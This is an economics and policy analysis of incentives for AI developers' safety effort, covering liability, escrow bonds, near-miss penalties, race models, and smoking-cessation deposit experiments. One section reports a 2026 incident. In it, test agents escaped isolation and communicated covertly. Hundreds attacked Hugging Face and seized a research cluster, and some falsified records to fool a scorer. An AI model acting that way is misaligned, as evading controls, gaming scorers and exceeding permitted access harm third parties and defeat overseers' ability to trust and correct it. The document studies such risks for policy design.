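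Biais and colleagues suggest using the contract as a model for regulation and compare it to rules that limit a bank's size according to its capital. They would combine such rules with controls on managers' pay, so that pay depends on long records and falls after large losses. Under such a rule, the example firm could operate at 60% of full size with its existing $6 billion. If the cost of the effort fell in proportion, to $60 million, the firm would make the effort without any outside money.

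For an AI developer, shrinking might mean a lower limit on computing power, fewer customers, or a ban on selling its models for the most dangerous uses. The cost of safety probably would not fall in proportion. Trout describes much AI safety research as a fixed cost paid in advance. If the effort costs $100 million at any size, a smaller firm saves just as much as a larger one by skipping it and has less to lose.

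Halving a developer's computing power might not halve the harm either. The developer might still train a dangerous model, and it can't recall one that other people have already copied. Its former customers may also move to a rival that takes less care.

Keeping a balance large enough for a firm to survive an accident at full size is expensive because the manager is impatient for the money, and the expense is hard to justify when accidents are centuries apart. For the example firm, the condition in the article requires yearly profits of more than $20 billion after subtracting expected harm. With lower profits, every catastrophe would force the firm to shrink. The model also assumes that both sides keep to the contract, but a government that relies on a developer's systems might be unwilling to shrink that developer.

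### Whether large AI developers could pay

So far the example firm has had only its seizable assets to lose. In December 2025, Trout objected that the standard model ignores a firm's wish to survive. Trout draws on a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. If the example firm's owners expected future profits worth another $4 billion, they would have $10 billion to lose and would make the effort without a bond or a reward.

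The wish to survive can also make a firm less careful, if the greater threat is running out of money or losing to a rival. Suppose the owners expect future profits worth $20 billion, so they have $26 billion to lose and the effort saves them $260 million. If the expense and delay also raise the chance of commercial failure by one percentage point, they lose another $200 million in expected profits. This raises the total cost of the effort from $100 million to $300 million, which is more than it saves, so they skip it. Evans and Gilpatric find that care in such firms can fall even lower than limited assets alone would predict. Trout argues that AI developers are in an aggressive race for market share, which makes this case a serious possibility. Owners who expect a government rescue also have less to fear from a catastrophe.

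Trout also asked whether the main AI developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so Trout considers it extremely unlikely that any of them would be judgment-proof at that level. Many start-ups plausibly would be, because their main assets were software, reputation and staff. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so employees there can leave for a competitor.

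OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to classify. Either might have raised the money from investors, but investors might instead have rushed to sell, which Trout thought could have forced OpenAI into bankruptcy. xAI seemed safer because it had Elon Musk's backing and a large supercomputer. These judgments rest on company finances from mid-2025, which have changed greatly since.

Trout concludes that limited assets are not the main reason to expect the AI industry to take too little care. He says this surprised him, because his earlier work had treated them as the principal problem. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, but he offers no direct evidence about either man. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he says it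 did not fund the research. His conclusion weakens the best-known argument for compulsory insurance, but he still recommends a form of it on other grounds.

The $20 billion test reflects what insurers can cover, and a catastrophe could cost far more. A developer with $100 billion in assets that could cause $1 trillion of harm would pay up to $1 billion to remove one percentage point of risk, more than enough to cover the example firm's $100 million effort. But it would refuse to spend $2 billion for the same reduction, even though this would prevent $10 billion in expected harm. Such a developer can afford to test its models carefully but may still have too little reason to accept a long, expensive launch delay.

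## What a clean record proves and how it can be imitated

Even if a developer could cover the loss from a catastrophe, a clean record would be weak evidence that it is careful. For example, if a careful firm has a 99% chance of going five years without a catastrophe and a careless firm has a 98% chance, five clean years are only about 1.01 times as likely at the careful firm. A regulator who began with even odds that a firm was careful would put the probability at 50.3% after those five years.

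More clean periods would help if they were independent and the firm's habits stayed the same. The likelihood ratios would multiply, so the record would favour care by 20 to 1 after about 295 periods, or 1,475 years. Even a careful firm would have only a 5% chance of a run that long. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence than a clean period, but it is only twice as likely at a careless firm as at a careful one. After a catastrophe, a regulator who began with even odds would still see a one-in-three chance that the firm had been careful.

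A firm can avoid disaster without any effort. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, compare two employees whose effort costs them £10,000. A scientist who works hard has a 1% chance of making a valuable invention, and one who doesn't has no chance. A diligent risk manager prevents a collapse that would otherwise happen 1% of the time. Each needs a £1 million bonus to make the effort worthwhile. The scientist collects it only 1% of the time, so the firm expects to pay £10,000, while the diligent risk manager always collects it. If the risk manager dislikes risk as much as people typically do in experiments, the firm's cost falls to about £330,000, still 33 times the cost of the effort.

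Makers of self-driving cars face the same arithmetic. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive without a failure to demonstrate their safety. If *R* is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure and *C* is the required level of confidence, the number of miles is

*n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)*.

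American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

A reliability researcher objected to this approach in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, because nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justified some confidence before it went on the road. The researcher and colleagues asked how much safe driving could add to that confidence. They found that strong claims were still hard to prove and that the final confidence depended heavily on the initial confidence. If good inspections had made a regulator 90% sure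 that the example firm was careful, five clean years would raise that to only 90.1%.

### A fund manager with no skill

A careless firm may deliberately choose risks that make its record look good until disaster strikes. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) describes the general incentive: people who share in gains but not losses, and who are judged only on past performance, do best by hiding risk in rare, large losses.

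Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, proved how far a clean record can be imitated in finance. Their earlier working paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), illustrates the method with an invented manager called Oz, who has $100 million from investors and no investment skill. He charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above the 4% that government bonds pay.

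Oz sells contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if the stock market rises above a certain level by the end of the year, an event with a 10% chance. He charges the fair price of $100,000 each. He puts the proceeds and the original $100 million into government bonds, which gives him enough to honour 111 contracts.

Nine times in ten, the manager owes the buyers nothing and the fund grows to $115.5 million, which looks like an excellent year. One time in ten, he pays out $111 million and leaves his investors with about $4.5 million. Before fees, the fund's average return is no better than that of the bonds. But if he does this every year for five years, he can expect to earn more than $19 million, and there is a 59% chance that the fund never crashes and nobody finds out.

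The same method can copy any record of steady gains. A skilled manager who beats the bonds by 3% a year for ten years ends up 34% ahead of them. A fair bet that turns $1 into $1.34 has a 74% chance of winning, so an unskilled manager can produce the same record 74% of the time and expect at least 74% of the skilled manager's fees. More impressive records are harder to copy. An unskilled manager has only a 15% chance of matching a record of beating the bonds by 10% a year for 20 years.

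Investors would need a very long time to detect the fraud from returns alone. Noe and Young consider an investor who starts with even odds that a manager is talented and sees returns 8% above the market every year. The investor would need about 38 years of such returns to be 95% sure that the manager is talented.

### Why deferral, clawbacks and escrow fail

Deferring pay gives the hidden risk time to appear, but the imitator's apparent gains compound in the meantime. Noe and Young describe a trader with $500 million who beats the market by 5% each year by taking a 5% yearly risk of losing everything. If the bank pays the trader a fifth of the apparent gain each year, the trader receives about $5 million a year. If it instead pays a fifth of the total gain after five years, the trader has a 77% chance of receiving about $28 million. Either way, the trader gets about $21 million on average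 over the five years.

A clawback that recovers every fee after a crash gives the manager the same stake as deferral, so it fails in the same way. Foster and Young also considered making managers invest in their own funds. In their model, this doesn't change the ratio of the unskilled manager's expected wealth to the skilled manager's, even if managers can't offset the risk with private trades.

A deposit in escrow exposes the imitator to a real loss, but it also deters skilled managers. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 million for ten years, during which it earns only the bond return, and will forfeit it if the fund crashes. All sums here are measured relative to that return. An imitator of the 3% record has a 26% chance of losing the deposit, and so needs a fee of at least $3.4 million when the fund doesn't crash to break even. A skilled manager expects to keep the deposit, but could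 have earned an extra $3.4 million by investing it personally. Any fee too small to attract the imitator is therefore too small to attract the skilled manager. The match is exact if neither minds risk.

### What carries over to AI developers

A developer that skips safety work makes a trade like Oz's. It saves $100 million and perhaps launches sooner, but accepts a small extra chance of ruin. Imitation is even easier here than in finance. Oz's method would earn 74% of the skilled manager's fees in the ten-year case, while the careless firm in the example collects a reward for a clean record 99% as often as the careful one.

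But the result about escrow does not carry over to AI developers, because it depends on skilled managers having a better use for the deposit than unskilled ones. A careful developer gives up no more than a careless one by locking up cash, and is half as likely to forfeit it. So in principle, a bond combined with a bonus could attract careful developers and keep careless ones out. The obstacle is again the size of the stake, which is at least $10 billion for the example firm.

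Fund managers also have much more freedom than AI developers to choose their risks. Oz can decide in advance to take a 10% chance of ruin and buy it at a fair price. A developer cannot choose the odds of a catastrophe so precisely, and may not even know them. A developer also has incidents of many sizes, while Oz's fund either does well or collapses. And an auditor can check whether the developer ran its tests.

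Even in finance, a better contract may discourage skilled managers from gambling. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling*, model managers who may pass up profitable strategies in favor of trades that temporarily make them look better but carry hidden risks. They propose long-term contracts in which the timing of pay depends on performance. This is compatible with Foster and Young, who asked whether a contract could keep out managers with no skill. A developer that could take care but is tempted not to is more like Makarov and Plantin's managers.

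### Paying on smaller signals

A regulator could instead pay developers for having few near misses, which are incidents that do little or no harm but reveal a danger of much greater harm. Suppose that near misses occur independently, and that a careless developer averages ten a year and a careful one averages five. A careful developer would typically have ten in two years, and that count is more than 20 times as likely for a careful developer as for a careless one. Two years with that count would thus provide as much evidence of care as 295 five-year periods without a catastrophe.

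The payment could also be much smaller. If the regulator rewarded firms that had 14 or fewer near misses in two years, a careful firm would qualify 91.7% of the time and a careless one 10.5% of the time. Ignoring the cost of delay, a reward of about $123 million would justify the $100 million effort, compared with $10 billion if the reward depended on a catastrophe-free record.

It takes fewer miles to show that self-driving cars are safe when the events being counted are common. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million clean miles could be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries and crashes, compared with 275 million for deaths. Waymo (2026), a robotaxi company, reported that over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta its cars had 86% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a statistically significant difference. A record of no crashes with serious or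 fatal injuries over that distance would prove little by itself, because human drivers would have had only about 1.2, and a fleet only as safe as they are would have a 30% chance of having none.

Minor failures are evidence about the risk of a catastrophe only if they share a cause with it. Better pedestrian detection should prevent both minor and fatal collisions, but it would not stop a hacker from crashing thousands of cars at once. Similarly, a company's chatbot may give fewer harmful answers while its most dangerous model remains easy to steal.

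Even if the two risks usually fall together, a reward gives the firm a reason to reduce near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the example firm finds a $20 million filter that halves its near misses but leaves the risk of catastrophe at 2%. Installing it raises the expected reward by $100 million, so the firm expects to gain $80 million. The regulator can make this harder by choosing signals that are expensive to improve except by reducing the underlying danger, but it would need to know a good deal about what could cause the catastrophe.

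Hiding near misses may cost a firm even less. If a careless firm's engineers record only half of them, its count looks like a careful firm's. The firm is then rewarded for hiding near misses, and its engineers lose reports they could have learned from. If audits would catch the concealment 20% of the time, a penalty of about $500 million would cancel the $100 million gain. The example firm could at least pay that, but the law would have to define a near miss clearly enough for concealment to be proved.

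### Comparing firms and inspecting them

Comparing developers can remove some of the luck from these counts. If a wave of cyberattacks doubles everyone's incidents, a careful firm should still have fewer than its rivals. The comparison must adjust for how much each firm's systems are used, because 20 incidents in a billion uses is a better record than ten in 100 million. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that made this adjustment and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

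But dividing incidents by use is not enough to make records comparable. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that comparisons of driving safety also depend on location, road type and operating conditions. Quartz (2026) noted, for example, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. A developer that sells to biology laboratories likewise faces different dangers from one that sells to schools, and a firm that looks harder for incidents will find more of them.

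Comparing firms also fails if they all neglect the same danger, because the least careless firm still ranks first. Catastrophes are too rare to use for ranking firms. If ten careless developers faced independent risks, there would be an 82% chance that all ten had clean records after five years. A firm whose reward depends on beating its rivals also has less reason to tell them about a flaw it has found.

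Foster and Young concluded in 2010 that deferral and clawbacks will not stop managers from gaming their fees unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. The equivalent for a developer would be an inspection of its test results, internal incident records and reasons for launching. Suppose an inspection passes 80% of careful firms and 40% of careless ones. A pass then doubles the odds that the firm is careful. Without inspection, it would take about 68 clean five-year periods to double those odds.

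A $250 million reward for passing the inspection would justify the example firm's effort. Also requiring five years without a catastrophe would not change that figure, because almost all the useful evidence comes from the inspection. The added condition might still encourage care after the inspectors leave, but only weakly, like any other reward of that size for a clean record.

The reward's effect then depends on whether inspectors can recognise careful work. Noe and Young contrast an army sentry, whom anyone can catch sleeping, with a financial analyst, who may be looking for hidden dangers or only pretending to. Outsiders may be unable to prove which the analyst is doing. If careless developers learned what inspectors looked for and began to pass 70% of the time, the necessary reward would rise from $250 million to $1 billion.

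## Triggers that act before a catastrophe

An inspection can trigger payments before anything has gone wrong. This matters most for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to collect a penalty. A reward for a clean record would still have some effect in principle, because the developer's owners must survive to receive it, but it would cost as much as it does for any other rare catastrophe.

Several proposals therefore attach the payment to an earlier event, such as a launch without a safety certificate or an accident that could have been far worse.

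### Why a shared catastrophe does not slow a race

People often assume that developers will hold back once the possible disaster is bad enough, since they would suffer from it too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason to doubt this. In Tan's model, two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the leader wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise the system causes a ruin that costs each side *D*. In the simplest version, the follower gets no share of the prize but suffers the same ruin. The expected payoffs are

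*leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*follower: −(1 − π)D*.

Each rival prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I ÷ π*. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this choice, because the ruin term in a rival's payoff is the same whether or not it leads.

Suppose the investment is $100 billion, ruin costs each side $1 trillion, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. The rivals will deploy as soon as the prize is worth $111 billion. If it is worth $150 billion, the leader expects to win $135 billion and lose $100 billion to ruin. After the $100 billion investment, that is a net loss of $65 billion. But the follower expects to lose $100 billion, so leading is still better.

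A leader with no rival would wait until the prize was worth $222 billion, and a planner who counted the ruin on both sides would wait until $333 billion. Tan calls the range between $111 billion and $222 billion the "suicide region", because rivals deploy there even though they expect to lose by deploying. A worse catastrophe widens this range. If ruin cost each side $2 trillion, a leader with no rival would wait for a prize of $333 billion, while racing rivals would still deploy at $111 billion.

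The result depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will deploy. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from ruin exceeds the advantage of being first.

Tan also considers a developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it believes its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and the rival's only 80%. It then thinks that deploying first cuts the chance of ruin by ten percentage points, which is worth $100 billion to it. This covers the whole investment, so it would race to deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

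### An escrow for launching without a certificate

A cost that falls only on the leader does not cancel out. Tan proposes that the leader put up money before deployment, either in escrow or through a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if the leader deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the leader would wait as long as the planner would if the sum were twice the cost of ruin to each side, or $2 trillion in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much, but argues that a smaller sum would still cause some delay and that the method suits severe but survivable disasters.

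The paper is inconsistent about when the leader loses the money. According to the text, a leader that launches without a certificate forfeits it "regardless" of whether the system turns out to be unsafe. But in the payoff equation, the leader loses it only if the system fails, which happens 10% of the time in the example. The planner counts $200 billion of expected ruin, so the forfeit must be $2 trillion if it applies only when the system fails, but $200 billion is enough if it applies to every launch without a certificate.

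A guaranteed forfeiture also fits Tan's argument better. Tan says that a liability triggered by an existential catastrophe would be useless. The $2 trillion in the equation is useless for the same reason whenever the failure kills everyone, but a leader that forfeits $200 billion on launch day will notice the loss.

Even $200 billion is 33 times what the example firm owns, but the escrow may not have to be that large. A developer can avoid forfeiture by getting the certificate, so the amount forfeited only has to exceed what getting the certificate costs the developer. Suppose the prize is worth $250 billion, which makes leading worth $125 billion more than following. If certification takes long enough to give the rival a 40% chance of deploying first, it costs the developer 40% of $125 billion, or $50 billion. The developer will wait for the certificate if it would otherwise forfeit more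 than that. Waiting costs less if the rival's government also requires a certificate.

Outside a race, the sum can be far smaller. The example firm saves $100 million by skipping the safety effort. If a certifier could always tell whether the firm had made the effort, a forfeit of just over $100 million would be enough, and the firm could easily post it. When the trigger is the catastrophe itself, the stake needed is $10 billion.

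The escrow then depends on the certifier. If careless developers can get certificates, a certified leader faces no extra cost and will again deploy at $111 billion. Tan acknowledges that the escrow cannot work unless outsiders can audit the certification. Tan also warns that close monitoring may be dangerous near the end of a race. A developer that can see its rival is far behind has time to be careful, but one that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

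To reduce that pressure, Tan would combine the escrow with an agreement to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower a third of the prize would by itself delay deployment until the prize was worth $333 billion. The agreement would have to bind a winner that, in Tan's model, dominates everyone else.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a trigger that does not depend on a certifier. After a near miss, a court would order the developer to pay punitive damages, meaning damages above the victim's loss, to cover the catastrophe that might have happened instead. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability deals directly with the central problem of the most advanced AI. In an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil added that liability does not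 require the government to know how to make a system safe.

One of Weil's examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. Their losses are modest, but before the launch the developer could not have been sure that the system's misbehavior would be so limited.

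Weil's aim is that a developer should expect to pay about as much as the harm it expects to cause. The formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024). The punitive damages in a case are

*N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*.

*N* is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. *CP* is this victim's loss, and *CT* is the total loss expected across all cases that could reach a court. *EP* measures how closely this kind of accident is connected to the catastrophe, and *EA* is the average for all such accidents. *EP* is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected loss also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

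Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $1 billion. It also carries a 5% chance of a near miss that costs one victim $50 million, so *CT* is $2.5 million. If the near miss happens, the victim's loss is 20 times *CT*. If the accident has an average connection to the catastrophe, punitive damages would then be 20 times *N*, or $20 billion. A 5% chance of paying $20 billion gives the developer an expected cost of $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

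This works only if *CT* is the loss people could have expected before the launch. Weil suggests that a court could measure the harm the system has actually done, since the developer would withdraw it after the failure. In the example, the actual loss is $50 million, so *CP ÷ CT* is 1 and the award is only $1 billion. The developer would then expect to pay $50 million, a twentieth of the intended amount. To set the right award, the court must estimate the probability of the near miss as well as that of the catastrophe.

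The formula protects against a trick described earlier, in which a firm buys a filter that halves its near misses but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. The chance of a near miss falls to 2.5%, each award rises to $40 billion, and the expected punitive damages remain $1 billion. But a developer that eliminates near misses entirely pays nothing, however dangerous its system is. Weil accepts in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that developers might eliminate near misses without removing much of the danger. He responds by giving heavy weight to how closely each kind of accident is connected to the catastrophe.

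Limited assets cause more trouble. The example firm creates $1 billion of expected harm without the safety effort and $500 million with it. Suppose that no damages can be collected after a catastrophe, and that the effort does not affect the 5% chance of a near miss. The award after a near miss would be $20 billion without the effort and $10 billion with it. Either would take all of the firm's $6 billion, so the firm expects to lose $300 million whether or not it makes the effort. If the chance of a near miss were 50%, the awards would be $2 billion and $1 billion. The firm could pay either, and the effort would reduce its expected payment by $500 million, five times what the effort costs.

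Weil told Filan that juries don't have to be accurate, as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction. This is true if the firm can pay any award, but the example firm has only $6 billion. Suppose the correct award is $6 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $2 billion or $10 billion. The firm would pay either $2 billion or $6 billion, an average of $4 billion.

American courts also reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks they are unlikely to drop that requirement on their own.

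### Whether warnings come, and whether they help

Weil's plan depends on warning shots, which are smaller disasters that reveal the danger of a larger one. There don't have to be many, because developers may be careful in advance if they expect that a dangerous system will probably cause a near miss before a catastrophe. But a system might behave well until it is capable enough to do serious damage and get away with it. In an article for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil acknowledged that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warnings. He told Filan that such risks would need other policies.

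Tan is more pessimistic, claiming that a warning shot will not slow the race even if one comes. If a disaster convinces both sides that ruin would be worse than they had thought, *D* rises, but *D* cancels out. If each side also trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, the disaster gives both a stronger reason to win the race.

But developers can also learn from a disaster that their systems are less safe than they believed, and their estimate of safety affects how long they wait. If the rivals' estimate fell from 90% to 50%, they would wait until the prize reached $200 billion instead of $111 billion. That would still be far too early, because the planner would now wait until it reached $2.2 trillion.

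The two authors disagree less than they seem to, because Tan describes a warning that only provides information. Punitive damages fall only on the developer whose system failed, so they affect the leader's payoff but not its rival's. In Tan's example, the expected harm to both sides is $200 billion. A leader that expected to pay that much in near-miss awards would have the same reason to wait as one certain to forfeit $200 billion. Tan accepts that a warning shot could help if it were severe enough to make governments introduce such liability.

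The practical obstacles are larger in a race. With a 5% chance of a near miss, each award would have to be $4 trillion. A court might also take years to reach a verdict, and by then the leader could have won the prize.

### A fixed formula and a charge in advance

An earlier proposal, Hanson's *Foom Liability*, would leave less to the jury. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson expects many near misses for every disaster of this kind, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. Liability would be strict, and the damages would be

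*(M + H) × Fⁿ*.

*H* is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would set *M* and *F* in advance. The exponent *n* is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself, acting as an agent, working across a wide range of tasks, deceiving people on purpose, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control, or stealing other people's property, or its owner was negligent in monitoring it.

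Suppose *M* is $10 million, *F* is 3 and the victims lose $20 million. The developer owes $30 million if none of the conditions applies, $2.4 billion if four do and $197 billion if all eight do. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, gives every condition the same weight and treats matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. In this example, deciding whether a system was "deceiving" anyone would change the bill by a factor of three. One advantage of this formula is that *M* applies even when *H* is zero, so a developer could owe a large sum for an incident that hurt nobody. Weil's own formula awards damages only to plaintiffs who have suffered a loss.

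A more radical idea, known as apocalypse insurance, would make the developer immediately pay everyone it puts at risk, as a condition of being allowed to take the risk. No incident would have to occur first. American regulators value a statistical life at around $10 million, a figure Filan mentions in the interview. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people would cost the developer $80 billion, or $10 per person. Halving the risk would immediately save it $40 billion.

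This design gives the most direct incentive of any in this section, but the charge depends entirely on a risk estimate made before anything has happened. Weil makes a similar objection to taxing AI systems by their danger, arguing that a regulator who could measure that danger reliably in advance could simply decide whether to allow the release. Developers would also dispute every estimate, since lowering it from one in a million to one in ten million would save them $72 billion.

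### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how these triggers might work in practice. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when AI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

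OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research computing clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products.

The legal definition of an incident comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its sponsors proposed it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. The bill was therefore not in force during the attack. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had yet reached the House floor.

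The table shows how each trigger would have applied to the break-in if the rules had existed at the time. The $20 million loss for Hugging Face is an invented figure, and the values for Hanson's formula are the same as before.

| Trigger | Would it have fired? | What OpenAI would have owed |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | No | Nothing |
| Launch without a certificate (Tan) | No, unless internal use counts as a launch | Nothing |
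| A "critical safety incident" (House bill) | Probably | Nothing if it reported within 72 hours, then up to $1 million a day |
| A near miss with a victim (Weil) | Yes, if Hugging Face sued and won | Perhaps $20 million to $20 billion |
| A near miss under a fixed formula (Hanson) | Yes | About $2.4 billion to $66 billion |

The July 2026 event would not have counted under a reward for avoiding catastrophes. Tan's escrow probably would not have covered it either, because the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI used only for internal research. Developers test their systems before release, often with fewer safeguards, so a trigger that begins at launch leaves out a dangerous period.

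The House bill covers internal use and lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Nothing on that scale happened. Another is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Neither OpenAI's summary nor METR's report describes any such access.

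"Loss of control" of a model fits much better, because the agents spent days attacking another company without human direction. But the bill does not define the phrase, and OpenAI could argue that it never lost control because it was able to stop the tests once it noticed.

The remaining category is deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, always on a small scale, to fool an automated scorer. That scorer may or may not count as monitoring. The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so lawyers could argue for a long time over whether an incident qualifies.

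Even if the definition applied, the penalty would be for failing to report, so a developer that reports every incident on time pays nothing under this provision, however many incidents it has. The 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19 and the company disclosed the incident on July 21, which would have been on time. But in late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. If that was enough to start the 72 hours, OpenAI was about 50 days late and could have owed about $50 million.

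The range for Weil's award comes from two sets of assumptions. If a jury thought the tests carried a one-in-a-million risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe and a near miss was 50% likely, it would award $20 million. If it accepted the earlier figures of 1 in 10,000 and 5%, it would award $20 billion. The break-in provides little evidence about which set is right. The range for Hanson's formula comes from disagreement over which conditions were met. Four seem fairly clearly met: the systems were agents, had a wide range of abilities, used deception and stole data. Three more are arguable, including negligent monitoring.

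The break-in gives some support to Weil's hope that warnings will come before a catastrophe. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and dozens of others that METR had documented across all the major AI companies. Frequent near misses would make each award smaller and easier to collect. But many of these incidents may have had no outside victim who could sue. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, warned in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that this major warning shot might be the last.

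Its effect on the race is harder to judge. OpenAI called the event a "warning shot", quarantined the model, delayed some of its most advanced training and promised stricter safeguards. In the same statement, it referred to its upcoming Astra model. So the company slowed some of its work but did not leave the race, which is roughly what Tan would predict.

### Whether a developer would keep quiet

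Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and disclosed it publicly the next day. It might have decided not to disclose it if doing so had cost $20 billion.

Suppose a developer in that position believes there is a 50% chance that someone else will trace the attack to it. Staying silent cuts its expected liability from $20 billion to $10 billion. To remove that incentive, a court would have to charge $40 billion for a concealed incident. The House bill's penalty for a year of silence would be at most about $365 million.

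This threat does not work on a firm with limited assets. The example firm would lose its entire $6 billion by confessing, and if it stayed silent, at worst it would lose the same $6 billion later. The only way to make it confess is to charge less for incidents that it reports. With a 50% chance of discovery, that charge could be no more than $3 billion. Aviation authorities follow the same logic when they waive most penalties for people who promptly report their own near misses. However, the discount also weakens the firm's incentive to avoid risk. If near misses are 5% likely, a $3 billion charge gives the firm an expected cost of only $150 million for a risk that may be worth $1 billion.

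A law could also raise the chance of discovery by paying informants. Extinction Bounties, an unfinished advocacy website, proposes large fines for dangerous AI development, with the money going to whoever exposes it first. An employee who knew about a hidden incident would have a strong reason to report it. But employees might also stop sharing worrying results with one another, or delay reporting a small violation until it grew enough to earn a larger reward.

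A deadline that starts when a firm learns of an incident also gives it a reason to look less carefully. OpenAI did not recognise the problem from the observations in late May, and it says that the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Nothing suggests that this was deliberate, but under a rule with billions of dollars at stake, a firm could benefit from that kind of poor communication.

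Outside investigators face a similar difficulty. The METR and Redwood team worked at OpenAI by invitation, and OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR stood by its conclusions but reported that the team's worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. A court deciding on a $20 billion award would need the same kind of evidence, and a developer facing that award would be much less likely to volunteer it. Near-miss penalties on that scale would therefore need investigators with a legal right to enter and demand records.

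## Experiments on deposits, clawbacks and liability

In the calculations so far, a deposit and a reward that create the same stake have the same effect on anyone who accepts them. Experimenters have tested whether people behave this way. Their subjects were mostly students, smokers and teachers, with from a few euros to a few thousand dollars at stake, so the results are better evidence about individual employees than about large companies.

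### Smokers who could refuse a deposit

Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) provide the clearest comparison in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*. They recruited 2,538 smokers who worked for the American pharmacy company CVS Caremark or were relatives or friends of its employees. One group received only the usual advice and aids for quitting. Two groups could earn about $800 by staying off cigarettes for six months, confirmed by saliva tests. The last two groups had to deposit $150 of their own money, and those who quit got it back along with about $650.

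In both kinds of programme, quitting left a participant about $800 better off than continuing to smoke. With the reward, quitters gained $800 and people who kept smoking gained nothing. With the deposit, quitters gained $650 and people who kept smoking lost $150.

| | Usual care | Reward | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | – | 90.0% | 13.7% |
| Quit for six months, out of everyone assigned | 6.0% | 15.7% | 10.2% |
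| Quit for six months, out of those who accepted | – | 17.1% | 52.3% |

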